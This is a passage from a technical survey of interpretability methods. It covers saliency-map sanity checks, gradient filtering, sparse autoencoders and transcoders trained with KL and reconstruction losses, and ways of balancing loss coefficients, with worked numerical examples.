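EQO's loss is minus the logit, so γ = −R. While a unit is at or below its clean value, VM blocks positive γ, which means blocking negative R. VM's backward pass would therefore be identical to Guided Backpropagation if we ran it on the clean photograph. The two differ only for units that have risen above their clean values, where VM keeps negative R and drops positive R. AVM also reduces to Guided Backpropagation on the clean photograph. FGVis and IBM reduce to the ordinary gradient there, since the units that IBM blocks are inactive and pass no gradient back anyway.

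Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In their parameter-randomisation check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that explains the trained network should change a lot, as gradient maps and Grad-CAM did. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed on any architecture or dataset, even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

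In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones. The Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten digit still gave positive scores to most of the digit. They cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

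ClipGrad can reconstruct images too. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and McMillan started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the probability of a class, while the filter compared each activation with its value on a real photograph. The photograph largely reappeared, most clearly with VM, while AVM produced noise. They took this as a sign that the filter preserves the inner computation. But it also shows that the filter carries much information about the photograph into the optimisation, whether or not the decision depended on that information. A map could therefore outline an object simply because it is in the photograph.

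The published check of ClipGrad against random weights is limited, since both the earlier and the latest version of the paper show only one image. In the earlier version, Zhang and McMillan randomised VGG16 layer by layer and showed the IBM maps for a photograph of a sea lion. Randomising one layer made the map lose its focus on the animal, and each further layer made it noisier, but an outline of the edges remained. They attribute the outline to the early layers, which still had their trained weights and which the filter keeps close to the clean activations. This explanation is reasonable, since the early layers of a partly randomised network still detect edges.

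Adebayo and colleagues found that inspecting maps by eye is misleading. After they randomised several blocks of the network, integrated gradients still showed the shape of a bird, although the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after had fallen to about zero. The sea lion result also comes from IBM, which is less like Guided Backpropagation than VM is. The check would be more informative if it used VM on many photographs and measured the correlation between the maps.

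*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the check mixes the network's effect on the map with the effects of other factors. On tasks designed to remove these factors, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients did equally well. An unchanged outline may therefore reflect the test images more than the method, for example if the images contain one prominent object.

Photographs with two objects can also test the suspicion that a method only redraws the image, because such a method should highlight both objects whichever class it explains. Wagner and colleagues ran FGVis on photographs of this kind, including one of an elkhound and a ball that partly overlap, and the masks covered only the object of the chosen class. This is good evidence that a gradient filter can stay specific to a class, but weaker evidence that VM can, because FGVis lets negative gradients through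 as long as the activation is within its range.

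## How do output and activation losses work together in sparse autoencoders?

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder much as they test a mask that replaces part of the input. The autoencoder replaces one layer's activations with an inexact copy, which the later layers then use. Researchers can check whether this replacement preserves the network's output and how much it changes the inner activations.

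### Putting the copy into the model

A language model's cross-entropy on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or word fragment). To test an autoencoder, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the cross-entropy rises. They call this rise the cross-entropy gap.

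Researchers often judge this gap against the loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. Suppose the cross-entropy is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.2 with the autoencoder's copy of the activations. The autoencoder has then recovered (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2), or 98%, of the loss. This makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because zeroing a layer destroys nearly everything the model does. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% by this measure. But GPT-4 with the copy inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

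The cross-entropy gap also differs from the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the copy. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible next words without the copy. With the copy, it assigns 0.6 to the word that comes next and 0.4 to the other. The cross-entropy falls by 0.18, so the gap is negative, but the KL divergence is positive, at 0.02, because the output has changed.

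In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, choosing for each token the layer whose activations mattered most to the prediction. With 64 active features, replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered cross-entropy by 0.20, which they present as an advantage. But the KL divergence from the original model's output was about four and a half times that of a standard autoencoder trained on a single layer (495 against 109). Fine-tuning the decoder with an added KL term reduced the divergence to 98 and left cross-entropy 0.07 higher than the original model's. The fine-tuned version is therefore more faithful to the model's output, even though it predicts text less well.

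### Training on reconstruction error

The standard way to train an autoencoder doesn't use the model's output at all. If a is a layer's activation vector, the autoencoder computes feature strengths z and a copy â:

z = ReLU(W a + b)
â = D z + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and W, b, D and c are the trained weights. The loss is

L_local = ‖a − â‖² + φ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, which the literature calls mean squared error (MSE) although it is often a sum rather than an average. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Some newer designs, known as TopK, drop this penalty and keep only the K largest features. Because the loss doesn't involve the language model, researchers can store the model's activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for many autoencoders.

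An activation-matching loss can preserve the wrong information, because a large activation need not matter to the model. Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently from word to word, with typical sizes of 3 and 1, and later layers use only the smaller one. If an autoencoder can keep only one unit, its squared error is about 1 if it keeps the large unit and about 9 if it keeps the small one. Training therefore keeps the large unit and loses the only one that affects the output.

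Braun and colleagues found that an MSE-trained autoencoder for GPT-2 small devoted hundreds of features to a direction the model barely uses. Activations before layer 10 vary most along this direction. The MSE-trained autoencoder had a cluster of 593 features that all pointed away from it, while an autoencoder trained partly on the output had two features in the same region. To test whether the direction mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component along it with one from another text, except at the first position of the text, where the values are extreme. The output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 30 directions of greatest variance.

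A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three reconstructed the data well but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these, BatchTopK, found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, but only 43% in a harder version of the test. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders on the language model Gemma-3 1B. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to errors in predicting the sign of several features' joint effect on the output, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 across three tasks.

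Gao and colleagues found that, among autoencoders with the same number of active features, KL divergence fell smoothly and predictably as MSE fell. This relationship broke down when they changed the number of active features after training. MSE is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing similar autoencoders of different sizes, but a poor one for deciding which features to keep.

### FACE and the KL bound

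The argument that low reconstruction error does not guarantee the same predictions also applies to image classifiers. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses matrix factorisation, a method related to sparse autoencoders. It collects a classifier's activations for many images of one class in a table A, with one row per image, and approximates A as U Wᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, such as fur, and U gives how strongly each concept is present in each image. There are 25 concepts, and all entries are zero or positive.

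Suppose the classifier's last layer multiplies one activation by 50. An error of 0.1 in the copy of that activation then moves a logit by 5, which is enough to change the answer. FACE therefore adds the classifier's output to the loss:

L = ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the classifier's probabilities for the original activations and q its probabilities for the copy. Bhusal and colleagues justify the KL term with Pinsker's inequality:

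Σ_k |p_k − q_k| ≤ √(2 × KL(p ‖ q))

In the husky photograph, dropping the pointed ears changes the probabilities from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), with a KL divergence of 0.077. The inequality limits the sum of the three absolute changes to at most 0.39, and here the sum is 0.28. A low KL divergence therefore guarantees similar probabilities for every class.

Bhusal and colleagues go further and write that a low reconstruction error gives no control over predictions at all. That is too strong for a fixed classifier, where the weights limit how far a given error can move the logits. With large weights and realistic errors, however, the limit may be too loose to be useful, and their measurements on the classifier ResNet-34 show the consequence. ICE and CRAFT are earlier factorisation methods that minimise only the reconstruction error:

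| Method | MSE, ImageNet | KL, ImageNet | MSE, COCO | KL, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.596 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 0.600 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.462 | 0.458 |

On ImageNet, ICE had the lowest MSE and the highest KL divergence. Replacing activations with reconstructions can severely reduce accuracy on a single class. When CRAFT reconstructed the activations for "train" images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the classifier still labelled only 40% of them correctly.

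The inequality is weaker than the "faithfulness guarantee" that Bhusal and colleagues call it, because it concerns only outputs and would still hold if the copy reached the same probabilities through different concepts. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's main concept was hair and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's concept to be what the classifier relies on, but their supporting scores, versions of insertion and deletion that add and remove concepts, also depend only on the output. The deletion scores on this dataset of faces were also close, at 0.635 for FACE and 0.604 for CRAFT, where higher is better.

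### End-to-end training

Braun and colleagues took the opposite course from standard training and removed the reconstruction error. Their end-to-end loss is

L_e2e = KL(ŷ ‖ y) + φ Σ_i z_i

where y is the language model's output and ŷ its output with the copy inserted. Gradients flow back through the frozen later layers into the autoencoder, so a feature earns its place only by affecting the prediction.

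This leaves room for pathway rerouting, as it did with unconstrained masks. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a third loss, which also compares the activations at every layer after the replaced one:

L_e2e+ds = KL(ŷ ‖ y) + φ Σ_i z_i + β/(L − l) × Σ_k ‖â_k − a_k‖²

The "ds" stands for downstream. L is the number of layers, l is the layer with the autoencoder, and k runs over the layers between l and the output. The loss has no error term for layer l, so the autoencoder can leave out content that has no effect later in the model. Braun and colleagues concede that matching later layers may still bring in some features that matter little to the output. Each transformer block adds its result to the activations it receives, so unused content from layer l remains in later layers.

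They compared the three losses at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, choosing autoencoders with similar cross-entropy gaps:

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use over the dataset | Cross-entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error only | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The MSE-trained autoencoder needed more than twice as many features per token as the KL-only one to reach the same gap. In a comparison with equal numbers of active features, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the MSE-trained version's gap. Braun and colleagues gave the MSE-trained version a larger dictionary and twice the training data, but neither change brought it noticeably closer to the end-to-end versions. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as MSE training.

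However, the KL-only version had much larger activation errors at every later layer. After the first position, its copies had on average 31% of the original activations' length, against 92% for the MSE-trained version. Some of this error is harmless, because GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, so short copies can still produce the right output. But the KL-only version was still worse after Braun and colleagues normalised the lengths. The version with the downstream term had errors in the later layers almost as low as the MSE-trained version's.

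Retraining with a different random seed gave stronger evidence of rerouting. Two autoencoders trained with MSE learned similar features, as did two trained with the downstream term, but two trained with KL alone learned quite different ones. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of features can achieve the same output by different paths. If so, no single set can be read as the features the model uses. Agreement between seeds is only a minimum requirement, because a loss can also produce the same wrong features every time, as the 593 features for an unimportant direction suggest.

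Braun and colleagues also discuss Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. Their KL-only version did as well on performance as the version with the downstream term, but its features changed from run to run, which weakens this argument. Adding the downstream term addresses the Goodhart concern better than their argument does.

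The downstream term also did not make the features harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues had a language model write a description of about 200 features per autoencoder and scored how well each description predicted when the feature was active. When the autoencoders had similar numbers of active features, the scores did not differ between the MSE-trained autoencoder and the one with the downstream term. When they had similar cross-entropy gaps, the downstream version scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10.

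### A short fine-tune at the end

The cost of end-to-end training put many researchers off. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that most of the benefit comes from a few per cent of the training. He trained autoencoders on stored activations with MSE alone for 475 million tokens and then used both losses for the last 25 million:

L = ½ (‖a − â‖² + α × KL)

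The weight α changes at every step to keep the two terms the same size. This loss compares activations at the autoencoder's own layer, whereas the loss of Braun and colleagues compares them at later layers. It therefore still rewards copying content that the model doesn't use, but it keeps the copy close to the activation that later layers normally receive.

He tested the method on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Fine-tuning cut the cross-entropy gap by 20% to 50%. With 40, 80 or 160 active features on Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat training on both losses from the start, in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and had not converged. With 160, training on MSE alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, which suggests that the output loss matters most when sparsity forces the autoencoder to leave information out.

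Limiting end-to-end training can save far more than half the compute. Training with a KL loss requires two forward passes and one backward pass through the language model, and it cannot stop at the layer of interest or reuse stored activations. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations for six autoencoders at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute with end-to-end training.

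He also fine-tuned with KL alone. The cross-entropy was virtually the same as with both losses, so the activation term did not noticeably reduce output quality. Without that term, the reconstruction error was much worse, even though training had started from a good reconstruction.

It is less clear how much the features themselves improve. A rank-2 update, which changes the autoencoder's weights in only two directions, gave more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune. A small linear layer placed after a trained autoencoder gave about 60% of that benefit, but adding such a layer after the fine-tune gave almost no further improvement. Karvonen infers that MSE training leaves a simple error that several methods can correct. If so, a smaller cross-entropy gap may come mostly from better reconstruction with nearly the same features.

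Fine-tuning had mixed effects on SAEBench, a set of tests of whether individual features are useful. RAVEL checks whether changing a few features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without disturbing another, such as its language. The spurious correlation removal test checks whether deleting features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. After fine-tuning, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty did better on RAVEL but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK autoencoders did worse on RAVEL and better at removing spurious correlations, but the changes were smaller.

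Autoencoders trained end to end from the start had similar cross-entropy but clearly lower scores on several tests, including both of these. Karvonen suspects the cause is the order of the training data, because a KL loss needs whole texts, which puts neighbouring words in the same batch. Fine-tuning with 32 texts per batch instead of 2 made little difference, but he did not repeat that check for full end-to-end training. He also suggests that end-to-end features might be closer to the model's real computation but harder for people to interpret. SAEBench cannot test this, because it mostly scores how well features match concepts that people have chosen, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

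*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applied the KL fine-tune to transcoders, which are sparse components trained to imitate what a block of neurons computes from its input rather than to reconstruct activations. It found that the fine-tune can improve performance when the transcoder replaces the block.

### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, reverse the roles. They freeze a finished autoencoder and adjust the language model around it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trainable correction to each large weight matrix W₀:

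output = W₀ x + A B x

The matrices A and B are narrow, so they have few parameters to train. Training minimises only the KL divergence between the adapted model with the autoencoder inserted and the original model without it, with no activation-matching term.

After 15 million tokens of training, the adapters had closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap for a family of autoencoders on Gemma-2 models. On Gemma-2-2B, the method took 12 hours to reach a loss that an end-to-end autoencoder needed 243 hours to reach. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training was slower but ended with a lower loss. Although the adapters reduced the loss on average, it got worse on 37% of tokens.

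Without an activation term, the adapters could reroute the model's computation, so Chen and colleagues tested for this on 500,000 tokens. Adaptation moved the activations after the autoencoder slightly closer to the original model's. One likely reason is that the frozen autoencoder had already learned to reconstruct activations, so the adapters started with nearly correct ones and had little to gain from rerouting. However, average distance is a coarse test that can miss a change in how the model uses a feature.

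The snow classifier gives an example of such a change. Suppose an autoencoder at the classifier's last inner layer can keep only one feature per photograph and rebuilds the husky's activations (1, 1, 0, 0) as (1, 0, 0, 0), losing the pointed ears. The fox logit falls from 1 to 0. An adapter can repair the output by giving the snow unit a weight of 1 for "fox", which returns the logits to 2, 1 and 0 and makes the KL divergence zero. But the adapted classifier treats snow as evidence for a fox, while the original used the ears. Training would lead to this repair if snow and pointed ears usually appeared together in the training photographs.

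If the adapters sit only after the autoencoder, the list of active features still describes the original model's activations, because nothing before the autoencoder has changed. But any statement about what later layers do with those features describes the adapted model. If the adapters also cover earlier layers, as Chen and colleagues allow for TopK autoencoders, the activations also come from the adapted model. Karvonen points out that when an autoencoder has no fixed number of active features, early adapters can lower the loss by making the activations less sparse.

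Chen and colleagues accept that changing the model may be unsuitable for some purposes. They argue that anyone who inserts an autoencoder is already studying an altered model, and that their method brings it closer to the original. The method does bring the output closer. Their argument would fully answer the concern about changing the model if the adapted model were also the one in use, as with a classifier fine-tuned by ID-ExpO before deployment. The adapted Gemma-2-2B scored 50.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, without the autoencoder and 45.8% with it. The original scored 49.3%, so deploying the adapted model without the autoencoder would not lower performance on that test.

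For a single autoencoder, changing the language model seems unnecessary. Without changing it, Karvonen's fine-tuning did slightly better than adapters on all layers and much better than adapters placed only after the autoencoder.

### Replacing many layers at once

The case for adapting the model is stronger when a researcher wants to trace a computation across several layers, because each autoencoder's errors feed into the next and the loss grows quickly. When Chen and colleagues inserted seven autoencoders into Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-entropy was 7.83, and adapters reduced it to 2.78. Without such a correction, researchers tracing computations through the features have to include an "error node" for everything the autoencoders missed. Karvonen notes that this node is often among the largest contributors to the result, so the most important step may be left unexplained.

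*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extended end-to-end training to all 28 layers of a model. The aim was to explain how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length, differs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it came from. Each layer keeps the old model's block of neurons, with a transcoder trained beside it to supply the difference. The loss includes a KL term on the output and a normalised MSE on the activations of every layer.

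These two terms measure the network's error only when all 28 replacements are in place. Later replacements could learn to compensate for the mistakes of earlier ones, so the output would look right even though no single layer was replaced accurately. Hu and colleagues therefore add "bridging" losses. At each training step they pick a layer at random, run the text through the replacement model up to that layer and through the real model from there on, and measure the KL divergence from the real output. They also do the reverse, starting with the real model and finishing with the replacement.

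Without the bridging losses, the activation error stayed low, but the KL divergence rose substantially when Hu and colleagues replaced only some of the layers, most of all when they replaced the last ones. An error that is small on average can still affect the part of an activation that the next layer depends on, which is FACE's argument applied to a whole language model. With the bridging losses, replacing any tested subset of layers changed the output less than replacing all of them. They take this as evidence that the layers don't depend on one another to cancel errors. The sparsest version, with an average of 0.1 active features per layer and token, predicted a different most likely next token from the reasoning model 13.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the old model's blocks with no transcoders.

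The sparse component may not need to learn features at all. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a language model's own neurons in each block and corrected their combined output with a single linear map, which they trained on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. This method had lower KL divergence than transcoders on several models but much higher reconstruction error. Adding terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

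The comparison may favour the neurons, because their linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, and Karvonen's results suggest that a similar layer would help a component trained only on reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report evidence that does not depend on the map. When they retrained transcoders with another seed, the features that closely match a single neuron reappeared, while the remaining features varied much more. At the layer they examined most closely in Gemma 3 4B, the features shared between two seeds accounted for only 14% to 30% of all feature activity, depending on the size of the transcoder. An activation loss alone therefore does not ensure stable features either, at least in transcoders.

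## How are the balancing coefficients set?

Nearly every loss described so far adds an output term to an activation term, a sparsity penalty or an area penalty, so researchers must choose how much weight to give each term. This choice can change the explanation. In the husky example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 changed the selected map from the head to the snow. Researchers search for good coefficients, recompute the coefficients during training, or replace them with a limit.

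### Why raw loss values mislead

Comparing the sizes of the two losses is an unreliable way to choose the coefficient β, because the size of an MSE depends on choices that have nothing to do with faithfulness. Summing the squared errors over the 768 activations in GPT-2 small, instead of averaging them, makes the loss 768 times as large, so a β of 1 in one paper can mean the same as a β of 768 in another. If we double all of a layer's activations and halve the weights that read them, the network's outputs and the KL divergence stay the same, but the MSE quadruples.

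Karvonen found that the ratio of MSE to KL divergence ranged from about 50 to 1,000, depending on the language model, the layer and whether he had normalised the activations. If he had added the two without weighting them, the KL term would have made up about 2% of the total at the low end of that range and 0.1% at the high end.

Dividing the MSE by a typical value removes its units. Gao and colleagues compute this value once, at the start of training, so the MSE term still shrinks relative to other terms as the autoencoder improves. They also use an auxiliary loss, which trains features that have stopped activating to reconstruct the remaining error. Because the size of that error changes throughout training, they instead rescale this loss for every token.

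### Searching a grid

The most common way to set coefficients is to train with several values and keep the best result, which requires a definition of "best". Yoshikawa and Iwata choose the weights for ID-ExpO by a score on validation images, which they keep out of training:

score = η × accuracy + insertion + (1 − deletion)

The default is η = 2, so that accuracy and explanation quality can each contribute up to 2 points. Suppose one predictor has an accuracy of 0.93 and explanation scores totaling 1.30, while another has an accuracy of 0.90 and explanation scores totaling 1.38. The second scores higher with η = 2 (3.18 to 3.16), but the first scores higher with η = 3 (4.09 to 4.08).

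Equal maximum points don't give the two goals equal influence, because the choice depends on how much the candidates differ on each. If the fine-tuned predictors have nearly the same accuracy but very different insertion scores, the insertion scores will determine which one is selected, even at η = 2. The search moves the balancing problem from the training loss to the validation score, where the numbers have a clear meaning. At η = 2, one percentage point of accuracy counts as much as a combined improvement of 0.02 in insertion and deletion scores.

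Yoshikawa and Iwata gave the insertion and deletion losses the same weight, chosen from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and gave the penalty on large attribution scores a weight of 0 or 0.001. This small grid had six settings, each of which they could combine with two learning rates. ExpO-S and ExpO-F had three settings each and ordinary fine-tuning had none, so ID-ExpO had more chances to do well on the validation score. The advantage is probably slight, since the final scores come from separate test images. The grid did not include different weights for the insertion and deletion losses. The best weights may well differ, because only the insertion loss has a lower bound.

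The number of runs in a grid search grows quickly with the number of loss terms. The seven-term loss of Suhail and colleagues has six relative weights, so trying three values for each would take 729 runs.

### A penalty that only has to be strong enough

Some coefficients need little tuning. EQO's area penalty, which keeps each mask close to its target size, is one of them. Zhang and McMillan varied its weight on VGG16, with the VM filter switched on:

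| Area weight | Insertion | Deletion | Activation MSE, final block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.513 | 0.113 | 0.550 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.131 | 0.543 |
| 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.148 | 0.785 |

Raising the weight on the area penalty from 0.1 to 1.0 made almost no difference, while a weight of 0.001 reduced the insertion score by a third. This is because the penalty grows in proportion to the mask's distance from its target area, so each pixel above the target adds the same amount to the loss. If each extra pixel would raise the logit by 0.005, a weight of 0.01 makes the penalty for an extra pixel larger than the gain. The mask then stops at its target, and raising the weight further changes nothing. With a weight of 0.001, the gain is larger than the penalty, so the mask grows until further pixels would raise the logit by less than 0.001.

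Oversized masks worsen the pixel ranking as well as the area. If the smallest of the five masks already shows most of the image, the larger ones add little, and the average of the masks no longer separates the best pixels from the merely useful ones.

Zhang and McMillan use a weight of 0.1 because it is the smallest value they tested in the stable range. They kept it for ConvNeXt-Tiny, where they changed only the learning rate. They didn't test weights above 1.0. A much larger weight would probably fail too, because a strong enough penalty would outweigh the evidence about which pixels matter while a mask is still below its target.

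In the earlier comparison of masks, the L1 penalty was far more sensitive to its weight than EQO was, because the L1 weight determines the size of the mask, while EQO's weight only enforces a size that the researcher has already chosen.

### Rescaling at every step

The balance between output and activations has no such natural target. Braun and colleagues tuned a fixed β by hand for their autoencoders. Karvonen wanted to avoid that search, and computes the coefficient afresh for each batch of text:

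α = MSE / (KL + 0.00000001)

L = ½ × (MSE + α × KL)

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. If the MSE is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, then α is 200, the weighted KL term is 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the total loss is ½ × (2 + 2) = 2, the same as the MSE alone.

This works only if gradient descent treats α as a constant. With a stop-gradient on α, the gradient of the loss is

½ × (gradient of MSE) + 100 × (gradient of KL)

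Without the stop-gradient, α × KL would be (MSE / KL) × KL, so the KL divergence would cancel and the loss would become ½ × (MSE + MSE) = MSE. The printed loss would be the same, but the output would have almost no effect on training. Because of the tiny constant, the KL gradient would remain, but with a weight of about 0.0001 instead of 100.

Karvonen's equations don't include a stop-gradient, but his results imply that his training used one. Without it, his fine-tuning would have been ordinary MSE training, which would probably not have cut the cross-entropy gap so much. Anyone who implements the method from the equations has to add the stop-gradient. They also need to log the KL divergence separately, because the total loss always equals the MSE and so doesn't show whether the output is improving.

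The factor of ½ keeps the reconstruction part of the loss at 2, which should let the sparsity penalty's old weight carry over. Researchers have usually tuned that weight against the MSE alone. If the reconstruction part doubled from 2 to 4, the same penalty would be half as strong in comparison, and more features would become active.

The number of active features still drifted somewhat, and Karvonen suspects that the unshuffled activations were the cause. He added a controller that multiplies the sparsity weight by 0.999 after each step with too few active features and by 1.001 otherwise. A thousand steps in one direction change the weight by a factor of about 2.7, and his fine-tuning runs of 15 million tokens had about 7,300 steps, which was plenty to correct the drift.

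Under this rule, with α held constant, the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of ln MSE + ln KL. Training therefore gives a 1% reduction in the MSE the same weight as a 1% reduction in the KL divergence. That is a reasonable default, but Karvonen didn't compare it with other ratios. Since fine-tuning with KL alone gave almost the same cross-entropy, the output quality probably doesn't depend much on the exact value of α.

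The rule would be riskier for masks, because a mask that shows the whole image brings both losses to zero, while an autoencoder with a limited number of features can't bring either to zero. As the KL divergence approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the reward for revealing the last few pixels could outgrow any fixed area penalty.

### Equal losses can have unequal gradients

Gradient descent follows slopes, and two losses with the same value can have very different slopes. Suppose an autoencoder's copy of a layer has two errors, u = 2 and v = 0.2, that training can change directly. Later layers ignore the first and amplify the second, so

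activation loss = u² + v² = 4.04
output loss = 100 × v² = 4

The two values are almost equal, so Karvonen's rule would set α to about 1. But the gradient of the activation loss is (4, 0.4), while the gradient of the output loss is (0, 40), which is about ten times as long. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step on the sum of the two losses lowers the output loss by 36% and the activation loss by less than 1%.

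This may also be why the sparsity weights didn't carry over exactly. The sparsity penalty competes with the gradients of the other terms, and those gradients can change in size even when the total loss is kept at its old value.

GradNorm, a method from multi-task learning (training one network on several tasks at once), balances the gradients directly:

1. It measures the length of each weighted term's gradient with respect to weights that all the terms share.
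2. It takes the average of these lengths and sets a target for each term. The target is above the average for terms that have improved less than the others since the start of training.
3. It moves the coefficients so that each length gets closer to its target, which it treats as a constant.
4. It rescales the coefficients so that their sum stays fixed.

If we ignore the adjustment for slow terms, this would make the output coefficient in the example about a tenth of the activation coefficient. The combined gradient would then be proportional to (4, 4.4), so training would reduce both errors at similar rates. Whether that is better depends on the purpose, because later layers ignore u and the unbalanced step concentrated on the error that affects the output.

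Measuring gradients usually requires a separate backward pass for each loss term. For a sparse autoencoder, it would take almost no extra computation, because both losses affect the autoencoder's weights only through the copy it produces. The gradient of the MSE with respect to the copy is 2 × (copy − original), and the backward pass through the language model already computes the gradient of the KL divergence there. Karvonen balances loss values rather than gradients. ClipGrad comes closer to balancing gradients, and its coefficient disappears because its relevance weight gives the two objectives gradients of equal size at every unit.

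### Learning the weights

Another approach is to train the coefficients along with everything else. Gradient descent can't do this with a plain weighted sum, because it would shrink every coefficient to zero. Learned uncertainty weighting prevents that with an extra term. For an MSE it uses

MSE / (2γ²) + ln γ

where γ is a trainable number that acts as an estimate of the typical error. A large γ makes the first part small but the second part large. The best value is γ² = MSE. If the MSE is 2, the coefficient 1/(2γ²) is 0.25, and if the MSE falls to 0.5, the coefficient rises to 1. The weighted term is 0.5 in both cases.

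*Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) analyses this formula for networks that compress an input into a probability distribution and rebuild the input from it. Their KL term measures how far that distribution is from a standard one, not how far a predictor's output has moved. The paper finds that learning γ essentially keeps the balance between the two terms constant. Otherwise, the KL term would come to dominate as the MSE fell and block further improvement. The paper therefore computes γ from recent values of the MSE instead of learning it.

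If each term in an explanation loss had its own learned γ, the best values of γ would turn the loss into ½(ln MSE + ln KL) plus a constant. The gradient of this loss has the same direction as the gradient under Karvonen's rule, so learning the coefficients adds parameters but leads to the same balance.

Both versions have a drawback when the activation term is meant to prevent pathway rerouting. If training starts to reroute the computation, the MSE rises, and both rules then reduce the activation term's weight relative to the output term. In the earlier example, a rise in the MSE from 2 to 4 at the same KL divergence would raise α from 200 to 400. Karvonen's fine-tuning may have avoided this because it started from an autoencoder with a good reconstruction, but a map optimised from an empty mask would not have that protection.

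*SoftAdapt* (2019) sets the coefficients from how each loss has changed over recent steps, usually giving more weight to a loss that is rising, or falling only slowly. The paper tests this on a small sparse autoencoder for handwritten digits, trained with an MSE loss and a sparsity penalty. SoftAdapt kept the loss lower than the best fixed penalty weight, 0.0001, did on both training and validation images, and a classifier recognised more of the reconstructed digits. The classifier result is better evidence than the total loss, which depends on the weights on its terms. However, weakening a sparsity penalty also improves reconstruction, so the comparison is fair only if both autoencoders have about the same number of active units.

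### Setting a limit in place of a weight

Constrained optimisation replaces the question "how much does activation error count?" with "how much activation error is acceptable?". It minimises one loss while keeping another below a limit c. A common way to do this is to minimise

KL + λ × (MSE − c)

and to adjust λ during training. It rises while the MSE is above c and falls, but never below zero, while the MSE is under it.

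In the husky example, the head map had a KL divergence of 0 and an MSE of 0.5, and the snow map had a KL divergence of 0.077 and an MSE of 0.25. If the MSE is limited to 0.3, only the snow map is allowed, however low the head map's KL divergence is. If the limit is 0.6, both are allowed and the head map is chosen for its lower KL divergence. The researcher still has to choose the limit, but can base it on a measured quantity, such as the activation error that existing attribution methods produce on the same network.

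A limit can also select explanations that no coefficient would. Suppose a third map has a KL divergence of 0.05 and an MSE of 0.4, so its total loss is 0.05 + 0.4β. This is lower than the head map's total loss only if β is above 0.5, and lower than the snow map's only if β is below 0.18, so no value of β selects the third map. A limit of 0.45 on the MSE would select it, because the limit rules out the head map and the third map has a lower KL divergence than the snow map.

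The main risk is setting a limit that training can't meet, because λ then keeps rising until the output loss hardly matters. This could easily happen with small masks when the limit applies to activations in early layers.

Several recent methods already limit the size of an explanation. Karvonen's controller follows the same logic as the rule for λ, with a target number of active features as the limit. TopK autoencoders build the limit into the network and need no coefficient. EQO's area penalty enforces a target size with a fixed weight. An explicit limit would also work for activation error, and testing it against ClipGrad would show whether filtering gradients has any advantage.

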